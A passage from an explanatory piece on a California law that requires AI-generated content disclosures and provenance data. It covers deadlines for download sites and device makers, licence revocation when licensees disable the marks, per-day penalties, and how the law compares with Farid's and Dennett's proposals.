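| 1 January 2027 | Sites that offer AI models for download | Not knowingly offer a model that doesn't add the required disclosures |
| 1 January 2028 | Makers of new cameras, phones and recorders | Offer provenance data for what the device captures, switched on by default |

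The rule for platforms addresses their habit of discarding signed records on upload. The rule for download sites applies Farid's proposal to open models, though a site breaks the rule only if it knows a model doesn't comply.

The Act also shows how little a provider can do once others have copies of its model. If the provider learns that a licensee has disabled the disclosures, it must revoke the licence within 96 hours. A business that wants to keep its licence will probably restore the marks, but revoking the licence doesn't delete anyone's copy of the model.

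A provider that breaks the law can face a civil penalty of $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. The Act also protects users from one danger of the tracking dots by barring the free detector from revealing personal information it finds in a file.

Both laws leave the search for AI marks to platforms and to people who choose to use a detector. California also requires new devices to be able to sign what they record, but neither law requires the kind of phone Dennett described, which would interrupt a fake message.
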